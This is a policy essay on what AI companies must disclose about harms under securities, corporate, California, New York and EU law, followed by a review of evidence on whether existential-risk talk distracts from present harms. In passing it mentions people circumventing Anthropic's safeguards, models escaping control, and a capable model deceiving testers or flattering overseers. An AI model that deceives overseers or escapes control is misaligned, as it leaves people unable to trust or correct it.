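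Securities law also discourages companies from writing "could" about things that have already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Facebook, which had described the misuse of its users' data as a possibility after it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. The appeals court's ruling gives companies a reason to move from the first step of acknowledgement, saying that a harm could happen, to the second, saying that it does. This may be why Anthropic wrote that people "have been" circumventing its safeguards and may do so in future. The legal pressure applies only to facts that matter to investors.

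Lawsuits by injured users push companies to say less, and Chakravorti points out that Anthropic told investors its own warnings could be used in court, listing this as a risk. A company is safest when it warns of a type of harm in general terms without describing any particular victim. Much of the filing does this, apart from the passages on the break-ins.

### What Chakravorti found missing

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) compared the filing's risk section with a register of AI harms he has compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register has 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court proceedings, news reports and technical papers. It ranks harms by severity and records who suffered them and whether a remedy is ready.

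He gives three examples of people whose experiences appear in the register but not the prospectus: someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing material. He also found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise, though it conceded that human oversight can fail when employers press for higher productivity.

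The three examples fall outside what a prospectus is designed to cover, because securities law does not require a company to list the people its industry has harmed. They do not show that Anthropic was selective about its own record. Dutch officials used the fraud algorithm before Anthropic existed, the Polish doctors were using software that finds growths during colonoscopies, and the Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI.

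Deskilling is a better example. Anthropic sells Claude to professionals, and its own research institute asks how people will become experts once AI does the junior work, so the company knows about the problem and considers it worth studying. Chakravorti argues that it matters to shareholders too, because the productivity gains customers pay for look smaller once they count the time their staff spend checking the results. If he is right, deskilling may already be material under existing law, and Anthropic should have discussed it without any new requirement. Otherwise, the omission was lawful, and only a different kind of document, such as the Public Risk Statement he proposes, would fill the gap.

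### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's risk section filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic, according to Ortutay. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, so the 38 pages cover the risks of those businesses too. The difference partly reflects what each company sells, and it does not show that SpaceX was less candid.

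In January 2026, authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real women and of minors. Investors reading a prospectus need to know about possible fines and bans. They have no financial need to know how many people appeared in the images, how long the images stayed online or whether anyone helped the victims remove them. The people in the images would want those facts, but a company can comply with securities law without publishing any of them.

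OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In September 2026 its lawyers were preparing documents for a share sale, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), but Altman soon ruled out a sale that year. When OpenAI files, what it says about users in distress will be a good test of what companies disclose when the law requires it. The company has already estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and families have sued it over suicides, so the subject matters to both investors and the public.

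### What a public benefit corporation must report

Anthropic has a second duty to report, which covers more people. As a public benefit corporation, it must consider everyone its conduct materially affects, not only its shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains the difference using Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The price was so high that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest.

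Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such a company to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people affected
- the standards that the board uses to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives
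- an assessment of its success

On paper, this statement comes closer to a general account of harm than anything in a prospectus. A worker who loses a job to Claude is materially affected by Anthropic's conduct, whether or not the loss costs Anthropic anything. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards. Delaware does not require an outside audit, and the company has to publish the statement only if its own charter requires it. Anthropic does more than the minimum by publishing a report and promising a new one each year.

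The duty is also hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the interests properly, so a laid-off translator who owns no shares cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Chakravorti, citing a Los Angeles Times column, criticises Anthropic for describing "effort rather than results" in its disclosures as a public benefit corporation. This is partly fair. Anthropic's 2026 report does include some results. For example, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. Other examples describe work that has not yet reached a result. People using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, but a flaw is dangerous until somebody repairs it. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used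 Claude to turn clinic records into charts and noticed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the difference, but Anthropic does not report that any woman has had a safer birth as a result.

A more serious weakness is that all these examples are benefits. Anthropic could replace every effort with a measured result and still give a one-sided account. The statutory phrase about people materially affected gives it a reason to report losses as well, such as the number of jobs its business customers cut after adopting Claude.

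The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the obvious body to insist on this, since its members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects three directors and nominates a seventh, but the seventh needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot decide everyday matters and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

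Anthropic has promised money for at least one harm. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. It gave the labour market as an example of what the fund might address, because AI "could also cause instability for many workers", and it had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with that problem. The company has therefore promised a remedy, which is the sixth step, although its admission of the harm reaches only the first.

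OpenAI is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it adopted that form in October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until the autumn of 2027. A company can also give up the status, as xAI, formerly a Nevada public benefit corporation, did in 2024.

### California's two laws and New York's

Securities and corporate law apply to every industry, but lawmakers have also begun to write disclosure rules specifically for AI. California addresses catastrophes and harm to chatbot users in separate statutes.

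California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

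What developers must disclose depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk of a single incident in which the developer's model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

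Very large harms can therefore fall outside the law. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. Ten thousand biased loan refusals would not count either. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed to investors probably did not qualify as critical safety incidents, since nobody was hurt and the company found no evidence that its models had tried to evade oversight. Securities law covered them because they could damage the company's reputation.

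SB 243 took effect on the same day and deals with companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. The definition turns on what a system is capable of, so it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, although a company might dispute that. The law as passed in 2025 requires operators to:

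- make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps against sexual content for them
- report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many crisis referrals the chatbot made

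No size threshold applies. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. SB 53 doesn't give victims of a catastrophe that right.

The annual count is a step toward reporting how often a harm occurs, but it measures the chatbot's referrals rather than the number of users in danger. If two chatbots each talked to 1,000 suicidal users, and one recognised and referred 900 of them while the other recognised and referred 100, the safer product would look worse because its figure would be nine times as high. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is more informative because it is meant to count the people in danger. If a company reported both numbers, readers could work out how many people its safeguards had missed.

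New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, does not cover bias, jobs or electricity.

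### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes a model does if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act defines the risk less precisely than California does, by a model's effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

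A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can comply. Every signatory must assess four risks for each model the rules cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. The code's examples of these overlap with many of the critics' complaints, including damage to mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual images made without consent, environmental damage, threats to economic security and concentration of power.

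A company can still exclude most of these risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the European market and be able to spread widely. A developer could argue that the risk of sexual deepfakes is not specific to advanced models because small, old image generators also make them. The company makes this judgement first, but European officials can challenge it.

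The code's rules on incidents are broader than California's. If a model's involvement leads to a death, a signatory has 10 days to report it. It has 15 days to report serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

But nearly all of this information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies have to publish a summary of their assessments only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also record how much energy they used to train a model and give the AI Office the figure on request. The public does get a summary of the content used for training, which helps authors who suspect that a company copied their books.

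Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which harms fall between the laws

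The table applies the rules to four invented events.

| Event | Prospectus | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 243 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | No | Report to AI Office |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager who then self-harms | If lawsuits could be costly | No | Only a count of referrals | Report to AI Office if serious |
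| Employers stop hiring junior lawyers | As a business risk | No | No | If the developer judges it systemic |
| A data center raises local electricity bills | As a business risk | No | No | Training energy only, on request |

These laws correct selective acknowledgement in a few places. Large developers in California must now publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and chatbot companies will have to report at least one number about users in crisis. For jobs and electricity, no rule in the table requires developers to tell the public how much harm has occurred. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state on their mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason, but that duty falls on the firms that buy AI rather than on its developers.

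There are good reasons to regulate these subjects separately. A state can count self-harm cases and let victims sue, but it has to act against an engineered pandemic before there are any cases. An emergency office is the wrong body to receive reports of biased loan decisions. Separate laws do not cause selective reporting if each important harm is covered by one. But California wrote a strong law for catastrophes and a narrower one for chatbots, and left most other harms to general laws on employment, consumer protection and discrimination, which rarely require developers to publish anything.

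SB 53 also deepens the separation by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not about other harms. If a company misleads the public about how often its chatbot reinforces delusions, someone has to bring a case under ordinary consumer law and prove the deception from records that the company holds. Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason to check their statements about biological weapons than their statements about everyday use. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the same ban to any statement a developer makes about the safety of its models, without merging the laws or changing the definition of a catastrophe.

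## Does talk of long-term risk distract people from present harms?

California's rules on catastrophes are stricter than its rules on everyday harm from chatbots. Critics who say that talk of long-term risk distracts from present-day harms are concerned about results like this. Sarah Myers West, writing about Congress in the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech moves fast, DC doesn't*, argued that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" can draw attention away from what the government could already do. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need regulation.

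The distraction claim is really four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present-day harms.
- **News coverage:** stories about extinction take the place of stories about present-day harms.
- **Lawmakers' agendas:** legislators who worry about catastrophe do less about bias, jobs or deepfakes.
- **Companies' budgets and staff:** money and people go to preventing catastrophes that would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.

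All four claims are about cause and effect, so showing that extinction gets a lot of attention and that present-day harms go unrepaired does not establish them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this objection to the argument that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment. The release of ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction. Only the claim about public concern has had a direct experimental test.

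### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and balanced their samples by gender and political ideology.

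The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about present-day harms, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

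Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present-day harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might confuse how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

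The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some impressive results by luck alone, so they also calculated P values adjusted for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
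|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
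| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present-day harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes were increases, although only one increase was clearly not due to chance.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, with a P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had read about extinction thought that present-day harms would matter a little less, as the distraction claim predicts. A reader who saw only that experiment could reasonably take the claim seriously. But the drop did not recur three weeks later in a larger sample. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any real effect is probably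 small on a ten-point scale.

In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly, which is surprising because extinction would be worse than almost anything else. Participants may have been expressing a general feeling of seriousness more than a considered comparison.

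Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had used the distraction argument, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong. He said he had reached that view more than a year earlier.

### What one survey cannot show

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The qualifier is needed because the experiments do not rule out several ways such discussion could distract people.

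Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Somebody who follows the news may have read hundreds of such headlines since 2023, and the experiment could not measure the effect of that repetition. The control group had lived through the same news, so repetition may already have affected both groups.

The experiments also added warnings about long-term risk without displacing any coverage of present harms. Suppose a newspaper has room for one article on AI and must choose between extinction and a landlord's biased screening software. If it prints the article on extinction, its readers may worry no less about bias, but they won't learn about the landlord. An experiment could measure that loss by comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present-day harms, and testing what each group knows as well as how worried it is.

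Participants also did not have to choose between dangers when rating them. They could give every danger a high score, whereas a voter has one vote and a legislature has a limited number of days. Hoes and Gilardi also collected data on petitions and support for policies, but based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

Finally, the participants were members of the public, while many critics worry more about legislators, funders and executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, judges that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but do not show how talk of long-term risk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make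 documented harms less visible.

### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of test, which does force people to choose. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

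Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last with most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also scored badly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, because people chose its other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

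Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they are not neutral about communication strategy. But they also believe AI could cause human extinction, and they hope public pressure over jobs and children will lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risks too. They had no obvious reason to want the risk they fear most to rank last, which makes the ranking more credible.

The method gives only relative scores, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a poll is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The first-place ranking for jobs is therefore weaker evidence of what people would do.

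If warnings of extinction motivate people the least, they are unlikely to have captured the public's political energy, and search data fit this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news broke of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This present-day harm prompted searches that the warnings had not, although search figures jump with the news and do not show lasting concern.

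Weak warnings can still do damage. An organisation that spends its publicity budget on a message few people respond to can't spend that money on one that works. A critic could fairly call that a waste of attention, even if nobody's worries had shifted.

### What people say they fear

Polls can show whether people have stopped worrying about present-day harms, though not what caused their opinions. Anthropic commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, more than two years after the extinction statement. Participants marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

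Only three harms worried a majority of people: job loss (64%), becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Job loss was the most common fear in every state. People also chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". One would expect the opposite order if warnings about runaway AI had replaced more ordinary concerns.

Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but the survey's results were unfavorable to it. Only 15% of participants trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts and 20% trusted the federal government. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

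A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, had similar results without a developer's involvement. It found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% feared that people would use it to cause political chaos. These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because people usually express more concern when asked about one danger at a time than when asked to pick from a list of 20.

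However, job loss is an awkward example of a present-day harm. Both polls asked largely about what AI will do, and most people who fear for their jobs still have them. Executives have also warned about job losses, Amodei at length. The polls show that people worry most about dangers close to their own lives, not necessarily about harm that has already happened. They also predate the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed what people worry about most.

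### Does extinction dominate the news?

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who describes an "AI panic" in which journalists give prominence to claims about extinction. Later counts of articles do not support the idea that such claims dominate news coverage.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used the AI model GPT-4o to find 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI. An article could fall into more than one category.

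| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on thinking and mental health | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Existential risks appeared in about one article in 14, while job losses and other economic risks appeared in about one in four. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

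These figures are approximate. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they found, partly because many were behind paywalls, so the sample leans toward free news. They also compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples and found that it put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. But an error of that size would not turn 7% into a majority.

The same team reached a less clear result with different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Among American articles that reported harm, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental damage and 20.0% covered AI safety, failures and limitations. The second figure does not measure coverage of extinction risk alone, because the category also includes ordinary malfunctions. Within that category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable chatbots, whereas right-leaning outlets wrote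 more about AI that might annihilate humanity.

Environmental damage is the critics' best example. Data centers already use electricity and water, yet the larger count found about a quarter as many articles on environmental damage as on existential risks. But that does not show that extinction stories displaced environmental ones, since stories about jobs and elections took up far more space. The count also ended before most of the public anger over data centers.

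Coverage of AI risks has also grown too fast for long-term risks and present harms to be simply competing for a fixed amount of space. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles about AI risks rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Much of the space for those articles must have come from news about other subjects. Further evidence comes from *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), which found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

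Critics might worry more about a trend reported by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors media reports of harmful AI incidents. Such incidents are getting more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news. Product launches, investment, politics and warnings about the future could all explain the fall. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that attention to some is rising while attention to others declines or comes and goes. Nobody seems to have tested whether present-day harms lose coverage in the weeks after a prominent extinction warning, though researchers could do so with existing archives.

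### What lawmakers spend their time on

The first evidence about governments came within months of the 2023 statement, and it was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. But the British government's AI Safety Summit in November did give priority to long-term risks. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers that no country can handle alone, and that other bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. Critics could answer that the time a prime minister spends on long-term risks leaves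 less for present harms.

Other politicians resisted the warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A bipartisan US Senate report of 2024 largely avoided the subject of existential risk, and those worried about catastrophe were then the ones who felt ignored. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), a handful of lawmakers, including Mitt Romney, planned to press for action on existential risk.

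*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described specific measures in detail. Security, reliability and governance got more attention than social and economic risks. Few documents mentioned risks such as environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, and those that did seldom went into detail.

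Critics can use this finding as evidence of neglect, but it is weak evidence of distraction. A rule about a hospital's unreliable software, for example, counts as attention to reliability but has nothing to do with extinction. The documents also rarely mentioned the dangers of many AI agents interacting, which people worried about long-term risk take seriously. Hung and colleagues warn that a low count does not prove weak protection, because their collection leaves out most general laws, such as discrimination laws that apply whether or not an employer uses AI. They also do not compare the years before and after 2023, so their results cannot show whether attention to present-day harms fell when talk of extinction rose.

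The labels come from an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes errors. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes a wider set of more than 950 documents, listed "governance failure" among the risks covered most. MIT's *AI Governance Map* now warns readers not to rely on that result because the model misinterpreted the category. The study is more reliable for large differences between risks than for an exact ranking.

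Who speaks to lawmakers may matter as much as what they discuss. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Industry witnesses can shape an agenda whether they talk about extinction, jobs or competition with China. Their dominance is a good reason to invite other witnesses, but it does not show that talk of extinction caused the imbalance.

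Members of Congress have since raised both kinds of danger together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable where the discussion turned to existential fears, but members also asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI-made pornography of real people. California adopted its catastrophe law and its chatbot law in the same year. These cases show that a legislature can deal with both kinds of danger, but not that it gives each the attention it deserves.

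The balance may now be changing. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported in September 2026 that lawmakers of both parties were making proposals amid concern that developers could lose control of their models. Recent cyber incidents had prompted that concern, so executives' warnings were not the only cause. The next Congress will provide a better test than anything so far. If bills on deepfakes, hiring and electricity stall while bills on loss of control advance, critics will have a case that talk of long-term risk distracts from present harms, unless the first group was already stalling for other reasons.

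### Where the money and staff go

Charities that work on AI's present-day harms did not lose their main funders when the risk of human extinction from AI became news. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

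These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but little else. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on some of the money before the extinction statement, and the groups might have received more without it. A few large grants from sympathetic foundations are also weak evidence about funding as a whole, and there seems to be no reliable count for 2025 or 2026 that separates spending on present-day harms from spending on long-term risks.

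There is even less evidence about companies, although the distraction claim may be most plausible for them. A developer has a limited number of safety researchers, and Anthropic concedes in its case for a narrow risk report that work on different dangers competes for their time. For example, an engineer who is testing whether a model helps with pathogens has less time to test it for bias.

An engineer who works on long-term risks might not otherwise have tested for bias. She might have joined a group building generative AI, as most of Meta's Responsible AI team did in 2023, at a company less inclined than its rivals to warn of extinction. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues about similar commercial pressure on tests of social impact. In these cases, work on products, rather than on long-term risks, seems to have displaced work on present-day harms.

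*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that companies also have commercial reasons to prevent some present-day harms, because a chatbot that insults customers damages the brand. This incentive protects people from offensive answers better than it protects data workers or households with rising electricity bills.

No large developer appears to publish how many staff and how much money and computing power it devotes to each kind of harm. With several years of those figures, outsiders could check whether work on bias or users' mental health shrank as work on catastrophes grew, and whether the total safety budget stayed the same. If both kinds of work grew together, or both shrank while product teams expanded, attention to long-term risk would be a poor explanation for any neglect of present harms.

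## Does treating the two kinds of harm separately help or hinder reducing them?

Even if discussing extinction doesn't draw attention away from present-day harms, a team that studies only one kind of harm may overlook a shared cause or a remedy that would reduce both. But specialists often do better work when they concentrate on one problem, and a rare danger may need staff who can't be reassigned to the latest complaint.

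### Why specialists work apart

Someone investigating biased hiring software can collect thousands of its decisions, compare how often it rejects men and women, and check whether a correction worked. Nobody can study human extinction this way, so researchers who worry about losing control of AI test models in artificial situations and try to work out what a more capable model might do outside them. Work on hiring bias requires statistics and employment law, while work on loss of control requires computer security and machine learning. The deadlines also differ, because some dangers give little early warning, as Anthropic argued in defence of its narrow risk reports.

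Anyone who manages both kinds of harm also faces the problem that catastrophes are much rarer than ordinary failures. Suppose ordinary failures kill 50 people a year, and a catastrophe that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The catastrophe causes 1,000 deaths a year on average, 20 times as many as ordinary failures, but there is a 99% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years. If it doesn't, the records will list 500 deaths from ordinary failures and none from catastrophes, and a manager who has to show results will move staff to the ordinary failures.

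A separate team with its own budget prevents this. It can also protect people concerned with present-day harms. In a joint budget, someone who believes that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives could use similar arithmetic to leave nothing for addressing the harms of hiring software.

Some people who fear extinction from AI want to keep that risk separate from present-day harms for political reasons. Christiano (2022), who put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%, made this case in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. ChatGPT had just come out, and Christiano worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. Frustrated users might then turn against alignment itself, which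 could undermine efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

Christiano was mainly concerned with what the public associates with a word. He was happy to test alignment methods on existing chatbots, and he treated their false statements as an early example of the problem. He gave a reason to keep a company's content rules separate from its warnings about extinction, but little reason to separate the researchers who study the two kinds of harm.

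### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper agreed with Christiano about the risk of a backlash. But he thought that people who fear extinction lose more by dismissing people working on present harms, who should be their allies on regulation. He also argued that work on today's systems produces tools for later ones. Making driverless cars safe requires finding ways for a machine to detect unusual situations. Laws against discriminatory software establish what counts as harm and how victims can get redress, and they create a bureaucracy that could later delay a dangerous model.

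A commenter under Casper's post drew the opposite conclusion, that people who fear extinction should stand apart from critics of bias. The commenter wrote that the engineers building AI are the people to influence, and that many of them regard such critics as "annoying scolds". Casper relied on his own conversations and the commenter on an impression of engineers' opinions, so neither established whose goodwill matters more.

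Casper's technical examples vary in strength. Methods that catch a car's failure in fog might miss an AI that is deceiving its testers, because nothing in the car works to hide the failure. Chatbots' tendency to flatter users is a better example of a shared problem, because it can reinforce a user's delusion now and could later lead a more capable model to tell its overseers what they want to hear.

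In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI, so work on bias or privacy belongs to it as much as work on rogue AI does. They care about the label because it affects whom researchers work with and which experts politicians listen to. They want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. However, even with a common label, people would still need a way to compare a thousand unfair loan refusals with a small chance of disaster, which is the hardest part of judging on merits.

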